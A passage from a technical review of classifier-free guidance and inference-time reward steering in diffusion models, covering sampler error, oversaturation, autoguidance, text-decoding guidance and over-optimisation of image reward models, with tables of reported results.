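*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proved that classifier-free guidance does not sample from $p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$, even with exact predictions and infinitely small steps. This sharpened version of the class distribution is how the method's output is usually described, and it is the same tilted target as in classifier guidance. As with classifier guidance, the error comes from sharpening the noisy distributions instead of the clean one.

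Their simplest example has one dimension. The full data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and the requested class has mean 0 and variance 1. The sharpened target then has variance $2/(\gamma+1)$. Adding noise of variance $t$ raises the two data variances to $2+t$ and $1+t$. The score of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$ is $-x/v$, so the guided score is

$$-x\left[\frac{\gamma}{1+t}-\frac{\gamma-1}{2+t}\right]$$

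At $\gamma = 5$ and $t = 1$, this is the score of a Gaussian with variance 0.86. The true target with that much noise has variance 1.33, so the sampler pulls samples towards the centre too hard. Solving the sampling equations gives a final variance of $2^{1-\gamma}$ for a deterministic sampler and $(2-2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$ for one that adds fresh noise at each step:

| Scale $\gamma$ | Nominal target | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
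|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the deterministic sampler's distribution has about a twentieth of the intended variance. This loss is entirely sampler error, since the example contains no learned network.

Bradley and Nakkiran's second example has two well-separated clusters. Sharpening should leave the requested cluster almost unchanged, but both samplers shifted its mean. This resembles Chidambaram and colleagues' proof that samples bunch at the far edge of a class. The bunching may be less serious for images. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an analysis of a two-component Gaussian mixture in which the bunching vanishes in high dimensions, and *Angle Domain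 Guidance* (2025) finds that when there are many classes, it affects only those on the outer surface of the arrangement.

Bradley and Nakkiran describe guidance by splitting each step of the fresh-noise sampler into two moves. The first is a deterministic denoising step for the requested class. The second is a Langevin step, a short move along a score plus random noise, aimed at the sharpened version of the current noisy distribution. The score for the second move has scale $2\gamma - 1$, because averaging it with the ordinary conditional score, whose scale is 1, gives $\gamma$. Guidance at scale 4 therefore contains Langevin steps aimed at scale 7. The sampler takes only one Langevin step before the noise level changes, which is too little to reach the sharpened distribution.

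They then tried extra Langevin steps with Stable Diffusion XL, a public text-to-image model. More steps tended to improve image quality, while a higher guidance scale tended to improve the match with the prompt. With enough steps, the images were sometimes good without any guidance. Guidance may therefore improve quality partly by correcting the sampler's mistakes, separately from its sharpening effect. The equivalence holds only for the fresh-noise sampler. The deterministic sampler is more common in practice and is the main subject of *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026).

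### Where the saturated colours come from

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced the saturation to one part of the update. They first converted both noise predictions into estimates of the finished image. Let $D$ be the estimate with the label and $\Delta$ the difference between the estimates with and without it. The guided estimate is then $D + (\gamma-1)\Delta$. They split $\Delta$ into a part parallel to $D$, which is a multiple of the image itself, and a part orthogonal to it. When the parallel part points the same way as $D$, adding it multiplies the image by

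$$1 + (\gamma-1)\frac{\|\Delta_{\parallel}\|}{\|D\|}$$

If the parallel part is 5% as long as $D$, a scale of 15 multiplies every pixel value by 1.7. Pixel values in these models are centred on zero, so this pushes them towards both extremes, like turning up the contrast on a screen. In Sadat and colleagues' sample images, guidance with the parallel part alone added saturation and barely changed the quality, while guidance with the orthogonal part alone improved the images without oversaturating them.

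Their remedy, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the parallel part, caps the length of each update, and subtracts a fraction of the previous updates. With EDM2-S on ImageNet at a scale of 4, mean saturation fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and FID from 10.42 to 6.49. Precision stayed at 0.85 and recall rose from 0.48 to 0.62. With Stable Diffusion XL at a scale of 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID improved only from 26.29 to 25.35.

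The parallel part seems to explain only some of the saturation. When Sadat and colleagues left it at full strength and kept the other two changes, saturation was 0.37, well below the original 0.46. Removing either of the other changes hardly affected saturation, so projection was the most important single change in the finished method. But limiting the overall size of the updates evidently reduces saturation too.

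Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead attribute oversaturation to redundant information that builds up from step to step in the image's low frequencies, meaning its broad areas of colour and brightness. They reduce the update's weight there. The two accounts may be largely the same, because most of a natural image's energy is in low frequencies, so a multiple of the image would be concentrated there too. They don't coincide completely, however, since *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) treats frequency bands separately and still got more realistic colours by adding Sadat and colleagues' projection.

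### Guiding only at middle noise levels

The harm also depends on when guidance is applied. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, began with a one-dimensional class made of two clusters. They used exact denoisers, so no learned error was involved, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's examples. At a scale of 6, guidance pushed samples far outside the data early in sampling, and one cluster almost disappeared from the output. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored that cluster.

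At high noise, the blurry estimate for one class differs from the estimate for all images in overall colour and layout. Guidance exaggerates that difference, which steers every sample towards the same few compositions. In the middle of sampling, guidance makes pictures crisper by helping the sampler settle on definite features. Near the end, guidance has little effect.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore guided only within an interval of noise levels. On ImageNet at 512-by-512, this improved the best FID of the large model EDM2-XXL from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance in 6 of the 32 steps. The best guidance scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, which suggests that harm at high noise had been limiting how much guidance was useful. The Fréchet distance computed with features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, also fell from 33.09 to 29.16, mostly because recall increased.

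With Stable Diffusion XL, guidance at high noise simplified the composition and oversaturated the colours. Limiting guidance to the interval reduced both problems, although very large guidance scales still produced saturated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off one step at a time, but these single-step tests consistently underestimated the harm, so the damage seems to accumulate over consecutive steps.

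### Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

Strengthening the class label does not clearly explain why guidance also makes images look more realistic. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gain in realism comes from a difference in quality between the conditional and unconditional predictions. The training loss heavily penalises a model for missing parts of the data, so a model of limited size spreads its probability too widely, and unguided sampling produces outliers. The unconditional prediction is harder to learn and usually gets only a small share of the training, so it spreads probability even more widely. The ratio of conditional to unconditional probability therefore falls with distance from the real data. Guidance moves samples towards higher values of this ratio, which brings outliers closer to the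 data.

To isolate this effect, they replaced the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller, less trained model given the same label. They call this autoguidance. For EDM2-S on ImageNet at 512-by-512, they used a guide one size smaller that had received a sixteenth of the training:

| Method | FID | Distance in DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 52.32 |
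| Classifier-free guidance in an interval | 1.68 | 46.25 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 |

Each figure comes from a setting tuned for that metric, so the table shows the best each method can achieve. Autoguidance also works without labels. It lowered an unconditional model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

Karras and colleagues also tested whether the two models need to share the same weaknesses. They slightly damaged a good model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and its FID worsened from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy damaged twice as much in the same way brought FID back to 2.55. Damaging both models with extra input noise instead gave a similar result. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance didn't help at any scale.

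Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, measured how often a classifier trained on real photographs recognised the requested class in images from EDM2-S. Classifier-free guidance raised the rate from 90.0% to 94.9% without using a classifier, while autoguidance raised it only to 90.6%. Autoguidance nevertheless had the better distance in DINOv2 features, 38.50 against 51.80 for classifier-free guidance (lower is better). Making the class more obvious and making the image more realistic are therefore partly separate effects, and a classifier's accuracy mostly measures the first.

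Autoguidance can also oversaturate colours. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that samples became oversaturated above a guidance scale of about 2. The part of the update parallel to the image made up 50–60% of the update's length, and a version of Sadat and colleagues' projection raised the usable scale to between 2.5 and 3. Both models had the same task, so the oversaturation can't come from exaggerating a class label.

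### Which account later evidence favours

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested the earlier explanations against each other. They trained a small ImageNet model and used a much larger one to approximate the perfect prediction. At high noise, the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions was mostly information about the label, and guidance made FID worse. At lower noise, the gap was smaller than the small model's own error, and guidance improved FID by 4–10%. These results support Kynkäänniemi and colleagues on where guidance helps, and Karras and colleagues on the importance of combining a stronger prediction with a weaker one. They count against sharpening as the main source of better images.

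Backour and colleagues also reject Karras and colleagues' idea that guidance cancels the stronger model's errors. If it did, guided predictions should be closer to the true clean image than unguided ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published scale of 4.5, guidance increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times.

One proposed explanation is that guidance restores missing variance. Estimates of the finished image are averages, so they vary less than real images do. Extrapolation spreads them out again, and under this explanation the right scale is the one at which their variance matches the data's. This rule has no tuned settings, and the scales it predicted for eleven image, video, audio and other models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published scales. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it predicted 7.44, compared with the published value of 7.5.

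The rule closely matches the published scales, but engineers chose those scales by hand, so it may partly predict their taste. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FID was best at a scale of 1.6, while the rule gave 4.14. Raters in an informal study preferred the images at the higher scale. People can therefore prefer guidance well above the scale where FID is best, which is another reason not to treat a rising FID as proof of damage.

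### The implicit classifier is learned too

One objection to using classifier-free guidance as a control is that it does have a reward model. The implicit classifier's log-probability acts as a reward, and it comes from two trained predictions that contain errors. Ho and Salimans themselves cite evidence that classifiers built by inverting a generative model are generally worse than ones trained directly. Strong guidance might exploit the implicit classifier's errors just as it might exploit an ordinary classifier's.

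Simple algebra shows what guidance does to the errors. If $e_c$ and $e_u$ are the errors in the conditional and unconditional predictions, the guided prediction has error

$$e_\gamma = \gamma\,e_c - (\gamma-1)\,e_u$$

Guidance can reduce or amplify errors, depending on its scale and how the errors in the two predictions are related. If the errors are identical, the guided prediction has the same error at any scale. If they are unrelated but equally large, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma^2+(\gamma-1)^2}$, which is about 10 at a scale of 7.5. If the weaker prediction has the same error but twice as large, as Karras and colleagues' account would suggest, the errors cancel at a scale of 2. At a scale of 5, the guided prediction's error is three times the stronger prediction's and points the opposite way.

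Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, describe a less obvious way that guidance amplifies errors. Some errors only circulate probability and leave the distribution unchanged, so they are harmless in ordinary sampling. Guidance changes the distribution, so the same circulation no longer balances and moves probability to the wrong places. Luo and colleagues proved that, for one class of Gaussian mixtures and a deterministic sampler, these errors eventually account for most of the difference between learned and exact guidance as the guidance scale grows.

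Their evidence on images is limited to visual comparisons on CIFAR-10, where filtering out the circulating errors seemed to preserve objects' shapes under strong guidance. Learned errors can also do damage in other ways. In Chidambaram and colleagues' example, a tiny error leaves samples outside the data, and circulation cannot explain this because the example is one-dimensional and circulation needs at least two dimensions.

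Guidance can also move samples away from regions where the learned scores are inaccurate. In a small experiment by Bradley and Nakkiran, the learned scores were most accurate around one dominant cluster. Guidance at a scale of 3 concentrated samples there, and the results from the learned scores became more similar to those from the exact scores.

The reply therefore weakens the control for real image models, whose degradation may partly come from exploiting the implicit classifier. It doesn't affect the cases with exact predictions, where variety still collapsed and a cluster disappeared. Those cases are enough to show that strong guidance can cause damage even when the criterion it follows has no error.

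### Classifier-free guidance in text

Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the method to language models, with the prompt as the condition. No extra training is necessary, because a language model can already continue a text with the prompt removed. For each candidate token $v$, the decoder combines two log-probabilities and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1:

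$$\log \hat p(v) = \log p(v) + \gamma\big[\log p(v\mid c) - \log p(v)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Here $p(v\mid c)$ is the token's probability with the prompt and $p(v)$ is its probability without the prompt, both given the text so far. At $\gamma = 1$ the decoder behaves normally, and above 1 it favours tokens that the prompt makes more likely.

High guidance scales can favour very unlikely tokens. Suppose an ordinary word has probability 0.3 with or without the prompt, while an odd one has probability 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. The prompt makes the odd word 100 times as likely, so guidance at scale $\gamma$ multiplies its conditional probability by $100^{\gamma-1}$. At a scale of 1.5, the odd word is still 30 times less likely than the ordinary one, but at a scale of 3 it is 33 times more likely.

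Learned errors also matter most here, because language models have little data for estimating tiny probabilities. If the odd word's true unprompted probability were 0.0001, its relative weight at a scale of 3 should be a hundred times smaller. This failure resembles reward hacking of the implicit classifier, even though the decoder uses no separate reward model.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) guards against this with a plausibility threshold, which removes any token that has a very low probability when the model is given the prompt. The threshold has no justification in the probability formula, but it worked well in practice. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, an earlier technique that reduces repetition in text. Karras and colleagues compare contrastive decoding to autoguidance.

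Guidance can also reduce variety when none of the probabilities is tiny. If every token is equally likely without the prompt, the formula becomes $p(v\mid c)^{\gamma}$, which is the same as sampling at a lower temperature. Two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 then have odds of 8 to 1 at a guidance scale of 3, compared with 2 to 1 without guidance.

Text decoding also misses its nominal target, but for a different reason from diffusion. Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 whether or not the prompt is present. After A, the prompt makes no difference. After B, the prompt raises the probability of one particular next token from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers that of the only alternative from 0.9 to 0.1. At a guidance scale of 2, sharpening the distribution over whole texts would make 89% of them start with B. A decoder that guides one token at a time picks B only half the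 time, because it chooses the first token without accounting for the prompt's effect on the next one. It sharpens too little in this example, whereas the diffusion samplers in Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example sharpened too much.

Some language models work by diffusion instead. Masked diffusion models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds. Engineers commonly get an unconditional prediction by giving the model a fixed input, such as fully masked text. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) points out that the model's certainty about each position changes as the text fills in, so a prediction from a fixed input can become less suitable for comparison with the conditional one. It proposes masking the positions where the model currently has low confidence instead. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language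 Models* (2025) extrapolates the model's estimate of the finished output, as Sadat and colleagues' form of the update does for images.

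## Preference rewards in text-to-image sampling

Text-to-image sampling usually uses a reward model in addition to classifier-free guidance, so the experiments below mostly compare images from the same kind of model with and without the reward. The reward model predicts how well an image fits a sentence or how much people will like it, so it resembles a language reward model more than a classifier does.

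Researchers disagree about how serious a danger reward hacking is. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists it as a possible drawback of steering with an explicit reward. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, found the opposite problem with gradient guidance, which barely raised the reward in their tests. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, found that samplers can overfit to a scorer's biases by choosing among many images, even without a gradient. They call this verifier hacking, where a verifier is any network that scores candidates.

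### Five common rewards

| Reward | What it predicts | Reads the prompt? | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Human ratings of visual quality | No | CLIP |
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt | Yes | CLIP |
| PickScore | People's choices between pictures | Yes | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | People's choices between pictures | Yes | CLIP |
| ImageReward | Ratings and rankings for prompt match, looks and harmlessness | Yes | BLIP, another image-and-text network |

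HPSv2 is a weak held-out check on PickScore because both started from CLIP networks and learned from similar comparisons. ImageReward is somewhat more independent. An object detector that counts the cats in a picture is better still, although it doesn't measure whether the picture is attractive.

### Gradients and selection on the same reward

Gradient guidance works as it does with a clean-image classifier, except that the sampler follows the gradient of a reward computed on $\hat{x}_0$, the estimated finished image.

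Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, compared this approach with a gradient-free particle method called Feynman–Kac steering. Their sampler generates four images in parallel with Stable Diffusion 1.5. At five of the 100 steps, it scores each image's $\hat{x}_0$ and resamples the four, favouring those with the highest score so far. A correction at the last step makes the combined weight of each path equal $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, so with unlimited particles the method would sample from the tilted distribution. They set $\lambda = 10$ and returned the highest-scoring image.

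The experiment steered sampling with ImageReward and used HPSv2 and GenEval as held-out measures. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position.

| Method | ImageReward (steered) | GenEval | HPSv2 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.187 | 0.44 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.265 | not given |
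| 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
| 4 particles with gradient | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 |

The gradient and best-of-4 rows are close to a matched comparison, since both methods raised ImageReward by about half a point. Best-of-4 also raised GenEval by 0.08 and HPSv2 by 0.02, while the gradient left GenEval almost unchanged and did not change HPSv2. The gradient probably raised ImageReward partly through changes that don't make a better picture. If the gap arose only because ImageReward measures something the other two metrics miss, best-of-4 should have shown the same pattern.

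This fits the narrow definition of reward hacking. But the evidence comes from a single setting of the gradient method, so it does not show how results change with steering strength, or that stronger steering would make the pictures worse than unsteered ones. The inaccurate $\hat{x}_0$ may also have misdirected the gradient early in sampling.

Adding the gradient to the particles raised ImageReward by another 0.39 points, but GenEval by only 0.02 and HPSv2 by 0.005, so most of the extra reward didn't transfer to the other two metrics either. Adding the gradient did no visible harm, perhaps because the selection step could discard images that the gradient had made worse.

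With these settings, the gradient-free sampler can't move far from the base model. As in best-of-n, picking among four images can make an outcome at most four times as likely, so five rounds of redrawing and a final pick can make it at most $4^6 = 4{,}096$ times as likely. The small number of particles therefore guards against rare exploits, even though the nominal target is much more extreme. At $\lambda = 10$, a one-point lead in ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by about 22,000.

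### Particles that follow the gradient

Kim, Kim and Park's method, DAS, combines the two routes. It uses the reward gradient to propose each particle's next state $x_{t-1}$, then weights the particle by

$$w = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1})-\lambda_t\hat r(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the base model's step, $m$ the gradient-shifted step, $\hat r$ the reward of $\hat{x}_0$ and $\alpha$ the temperature, with smaller values steering harder. The fraction corrects for the shift, because it gives less weight to states that the proposal favours more than the base model does. The exponential favours particles whose predicted reward has risen. The factor $\lambda_t$ grows from 0 to 1 during sampling, so the reward has little influence while $\hat{x}_0$ is still a blur. This gradual increase is called tempering.

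Kim, Kim and Park used PickScore as the reward with 16 particles, which raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 0.220 to 0.256. The held-out scores also rose, HPSv2 from 0.284 to 0.303 and ImageReward from 0.41 to 1.06. Diversity measured by the spread of CLIP features stayed at 46.0, while the average perceptual distance between pairs of images fell from 0.662 to 0.647. On the larger model SDXL, four particles gave similar gains, and the average perceptual distance rose.

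The DAS paper says the method avoids overoptimization because it samples from the tilted target directly. The experimental settings make that hard to accept as the full explanation. The PickScore experiments used $\alpha = 0.0001$, so an image that scores 0.01 higher than another gains a factor of $e^{100}$ in the target. An exploit with that small a lead over ordinary images would dominate the exact target unless its probability under the base model was below roughly $e^{-100}$. A sampler with 16 particles probably doesn't come close to sampling from that target, which may be why the images aren't overoptimized.

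Their test of tempering supports this reading. They steered by aesthetic score and used ImageReward as the held-out check. Without tempering, the sampler over-optimised the aesthetic score, and ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles gave high scores on both. Both versions have the same final target, so the difference in results is due to sampler error. Tempering also kept the latents, the compressed images that Stable Diffusion works on, closer to the latents of real images.

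The three plain gradient methods in the comparison, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD, generally kept their diversity and held-out scores but hardly raised the target reward. Kim, Kim and Park ran each at a fixed guidance scale, matched to classifier guidance and adjusted by a constant for FreeDoM and MPGD. These runs show that weak gradients have little effect but don't establish how stronger ones would behave.

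At equal compute, with PickScore as the target and 1 to 128 particles, DAS beat two gradient-free methods, best-of-n and a plain particle method, on both PickScore and held-out HPSv2. So a reward gradient can improve scores on a held-out reward when particles and tempering limit its influence. The advantage can't all be credited to the gradient, because the plain particle method had no tempering. HPSv2 is also closely related to PickScore, so it isn't a fully independent check.

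In a test that allowed only 1,024 reward queries, one method that fine-tunes on the same kind of reward reached an aesthetic score of 6.88 but an ImageReward of −0.31, while DAS reached 6.77 and 1.25. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes such failures partly to the reward model's brittle gradients, but DAS used gradients too, so they alone can't explain the failures.

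### Gradient-free particles can over-optimise

Strong enough selection can exploit a reward even without its gradient. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by aesthetic score on 45 prompts naming common animals. Feynman–Kac steering without gradients reached the highest scores at every compute budget, and they report severe overoptimization on all the prompts. Their sample images come from a budget of 100,000 network evaluations, far more than Singhal and colleagues used with four particles. The aesthetic score also doesn't depend on the prompt, so nothing in the reward keeps the animal recognisable.

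Their alternative builds a tree of partly denoised images. It works in four stages, which repeat:

1. Starting from pure noise, the algorithm follows the most promising branches, with a bonus for rarely visited ones.
2. It adds a new branch by taking one random denoising step.
3. It completes the image from there with the base model and scores the result.
4. It passes the score back up the branch and updates the value of every state along the way.

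This replaces the blurry $\hat{x}_0$ with the scores of finished images. The value of a state is

$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\mid x_t\big]$$

Jain and colleagues hypothesize that this formula protects against exploits, because a high score that the base model would almost never reach adds little to the average. They judged by eye that the images were faithful to the prompts. The protection depends on $\lambda$. Suppose every image from one branch scores 6, while images from a second branch score 5, except for one in 10,000, an exploit that scores 9. At $\lambda = 1$ the branches have values of 6 and about 5.0, so the search picks the first. At $\lambda = 5$ the second branch's value rises to about 7.2, so the search picks it instead.

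A smaller test with class labels shows that gradients and particles tend to fail in different ways. Jain and colleagues used a classifier to steer an unconditional CIFAR-10 model:

| Method | Average log-probability of class | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only (DPS) | −0.002 | 0.486 | 0.551 |
| Particles only | −0.102 | 0.313 | 0.487 |
| Particles with gradient (TDS) | −0.046 | 0.487 | 0.469 |
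| DAS | −0.584 | 0.241 | 0.530 |
| Tree sampling | −0.305 | 0.195 | 0.542 |

Gradient guidance achieved near-perfect classifier scores and kept the images varied, but its FID was among the worst. Jain and colleagues observed that it produced images outside the range of the base model. The particle method without gradients had a better FID but less variety, because it converged on a few similar images. Combining gradients and particles without tempering resulted in both poor FID and low diversity.

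The two methods with the best FID had the lowest proxy scores. Their target, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, doesn't require maximum classifier confidence. The classifier is only about 85% accurate, so a method that gets a near-perfect score from it has probably overshot that target.

### Optimising the noise

A sampler that adds no fresh noise turns each starting noise into one fixed image, so noise optimisation can raise the image's reward by adjusting the starting noise. It generates an image, scores it, backpropagates through the reward model and all the sampling steps, changes the noise slightly and repeats. The reward model scores a finished image instead of a blurred estimate, so the error from averaging disappears.

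The optimised noise may no longer resemble a random draw. A Gaussian vector with $d$ entries almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, and Ma and colleagues rescaled theirs to that length after every update. But a vector of that length can still contain a pattern that random draws would practically never produce, and the diffusion model wasn't trained on such inputs.

Ma and colleagues compared gradient and gradient-free noise search on ImageNet, using a classifier built on the vision network DINO. The gradient-free version tried a few small random changes to the noise, kept the best and repeated. They estimated that a gradient iteration took three times as much compute as a gradient-free one. With roughly equal total compute, the gradient version improved faster at first but gained no significant advantage as both versions were given more.

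For preference rewards the fullest evidence comes from Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*. They tested an existing method, Direct Noise Optimisation, against DAS and their own method, Null-TTA. PickScore was the steered reward and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the base model:

| Method | PickScore (steered) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
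|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.232 | 0.339 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.382 | 0.871 |
| Noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.075 | 0.396 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.431 | 0.946 |

Noise optimisation reached a much higher PickScore than DAS, but its ImageReward was less than half that of DAS, and its aesthetic score was below that of unsteered images. It scored slightly higher than DAS on HPSv2, the scorer most like PickScore, so an experimenter who checked only HPSv2 would have judged noise optimisation the better method.

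### Optimising the text embedding

Null-TTA also follows the reward's gradient, but it leaves the noise alone and changes the model's text input. In classifier-free guidance the unconditional prediction comes from an empty prompt, which the model reads as a list of numbers called the null-text embedding. At each denoising step, Null-TTA adjusts that embedding $\phi'$ to raise

$$\lambda_1 R(\hat{x}_0) \;-\; \lambda_2\, c_t\,\|\tilde\epsilon(\phi')-\tilde\epsilon(\phi)\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{2\sigma_\phi^2}\,\|\phi'-\phi\|^2$$

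Here $R$ is the reward, $\phi$ the original embedding, $\tilde\epsilon$ the guided noise prediction and $c_t$ a constant that depends on the step. The two penalties keep the prediction and the embedding close to their starting values, and they weaken as sampling proceeds. The number of updates per step rises from 5 to a set maximum, which serves as the guidance strength. After the updates, the sampler draws three candidates for the next state and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

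Kim, Gouk and Hospedales argue that optimizing the text embedding prevents reward hacking, since the embedding encodes meaning and changing it should alter a picture's content instead of adding noise patterns. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this search space is larger than the latent space, with 59,136 numbers in the embedding and 16,384 in the latent for a 512-by-512 image. Any protection must therefore come from the diffusion model, which turns every change to the embedding into a denoising prediction.

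With HPSv2 as the target, noise optimisation and Null-TTA both reached 0.375, but noise optimisation took about 20 minutes per image and Null-TTA about 9. Null-TTA also had the better trade-off between HPSv2 and the held-out rewards, PickScore and ImageReward. Both methods use gradients, so the variable that the gradient changes evidently matters.

Their other results show that the embedding can also be over-optimised. When they raised the maximum number of updates from 25 to 115, HPSv2 rose from 0.347 to 0.428 and the held-out rewards fell slightly. This is the usual sign of over-optimisation, though they describe the small fall as success in avoiding it.

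The penalties also seem to account for a good part of the gain in ImageReward. With strong penalties, HPSv2 was 0.337 to 0.339 and ImageReward was about 0.78. Two runs with weaker penalties had almost the same HPSv2, 0.340 and 0.343, but ImageReward was only 0.303 and 0.642. The lower figure is below the unsteered model's 0.332, but it may be a fluke, because both weak runs put the same weight on changes to the embedding and the worse run had the stronger penalty on changes to the prediction. Even the better weak run had a lower ImageReward than the strongly penalized runs at about the same proxy reward.

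Null-TTA's extra PickScore gain over DAS came with little improvement on outside measures. DAS raised PickScore by 0.040 and ImageReward by 0.53. Null-TTA raised PickScore by a further 0.057 but ImageReward by only another 0.075. Its PickScore of 0.315 is also far outside the usual range. Ma and colleagues generated the equivalent of 32 images per prompt with a fine-tuned SDXL, selected by an average rank that included PickScore, and reached only 0.235.

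A held-out score can fall because the reward measures something other than image quality, even when the reward has no errors to exploit. For example, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales also steered towards images that compress to small files, and file size can be measured exactly. Noise optimisation cut the average file from 81 to 30 kilobytes, but the images got worse and their held-out ImageReward score fell from 0.338 to −1.541. Null-TTA reached 34 kilobytes with an ImageReward of −0.893.

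Two methods get their steering signal from trained networks. *HyperAlign* (2026) describes alignment as steering the sampling trajectory towards the tilted distribution. For each input, it uses a second network to produce adapter weights, which are small additions to the diffusion model's weights, so it falls between guidance and fine-tuning. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) takes its signal from a pair of existing models from reward fine-tuning and applies it to a stronger model. In both cases, the risk of exploitation presumably moves to the training stage, since a network that has learned to satisfy a flawed reward can pass on the flaws.

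### Searching over noises with a verifier

The simplest search, best-of-n, generates images from n starting noises and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Ma and colleagues ran it on FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, with the 200 DrawBench benchmark prompts. They used 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, equivalent to generating 96 complete images. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also graded the results out of 100.

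| Images chosen by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other score by about 2–3%. Ma and colleagues count this as verifier hacking, but it is mild, and the Gemini grade rose for every verifier. They note that the model could have produced each chosen image unaided. Fine-tuning on the same two rewards can make a model produce only one kind of high-scoring image.

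The trade-off may arise without any scoring errors. A scorer that ignores the prompt can correctly pick the prettiest of 96 pictures, and that picture may fit the prompt less well. In that case the remedy is a more complete reward, which is consistent with the average rank getting the best Gemini grade.

A second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, checks whether images match specific details of the prompt. Choosing images by aesthetic score lowered texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. That gain calls for some caution because the benchmark grades colours, shapes and textures with a BLIP network, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP. But choosing by ImageReward also raised accuracy on positions, from 0.243 to 0.315, and on counts, from 0.617 to 0.679. The benchmark grades both with an object detector, which has no obvious link to ImageReward.

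Ma and colleagues expected narrower searches to overfit less. One such search changes the starting noise in small steps, and another adds noise back partway through sampling and tries several continuations. On ImageNet, these searches preserved more variety than independent draws unless the steps were large. On DrawBench, they didn't reduce the conflict between rewards. When the small-step search used the aesthetic score, it scored 6.33, against 6.38 for independent draws, with the same CLIPScore of 0.69 and a slightly lower ImageReward.

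On ImageNet, the main harm was a loss of variety. As Ma and colleagues searched harder with a CLIP or DINO classifier, Inception Score and precision kept rising, but recall fell and FID eventually got worse. Even a perfect classifier could cause this loss of variety, as with classifier guidance.

### What over-steered images look like

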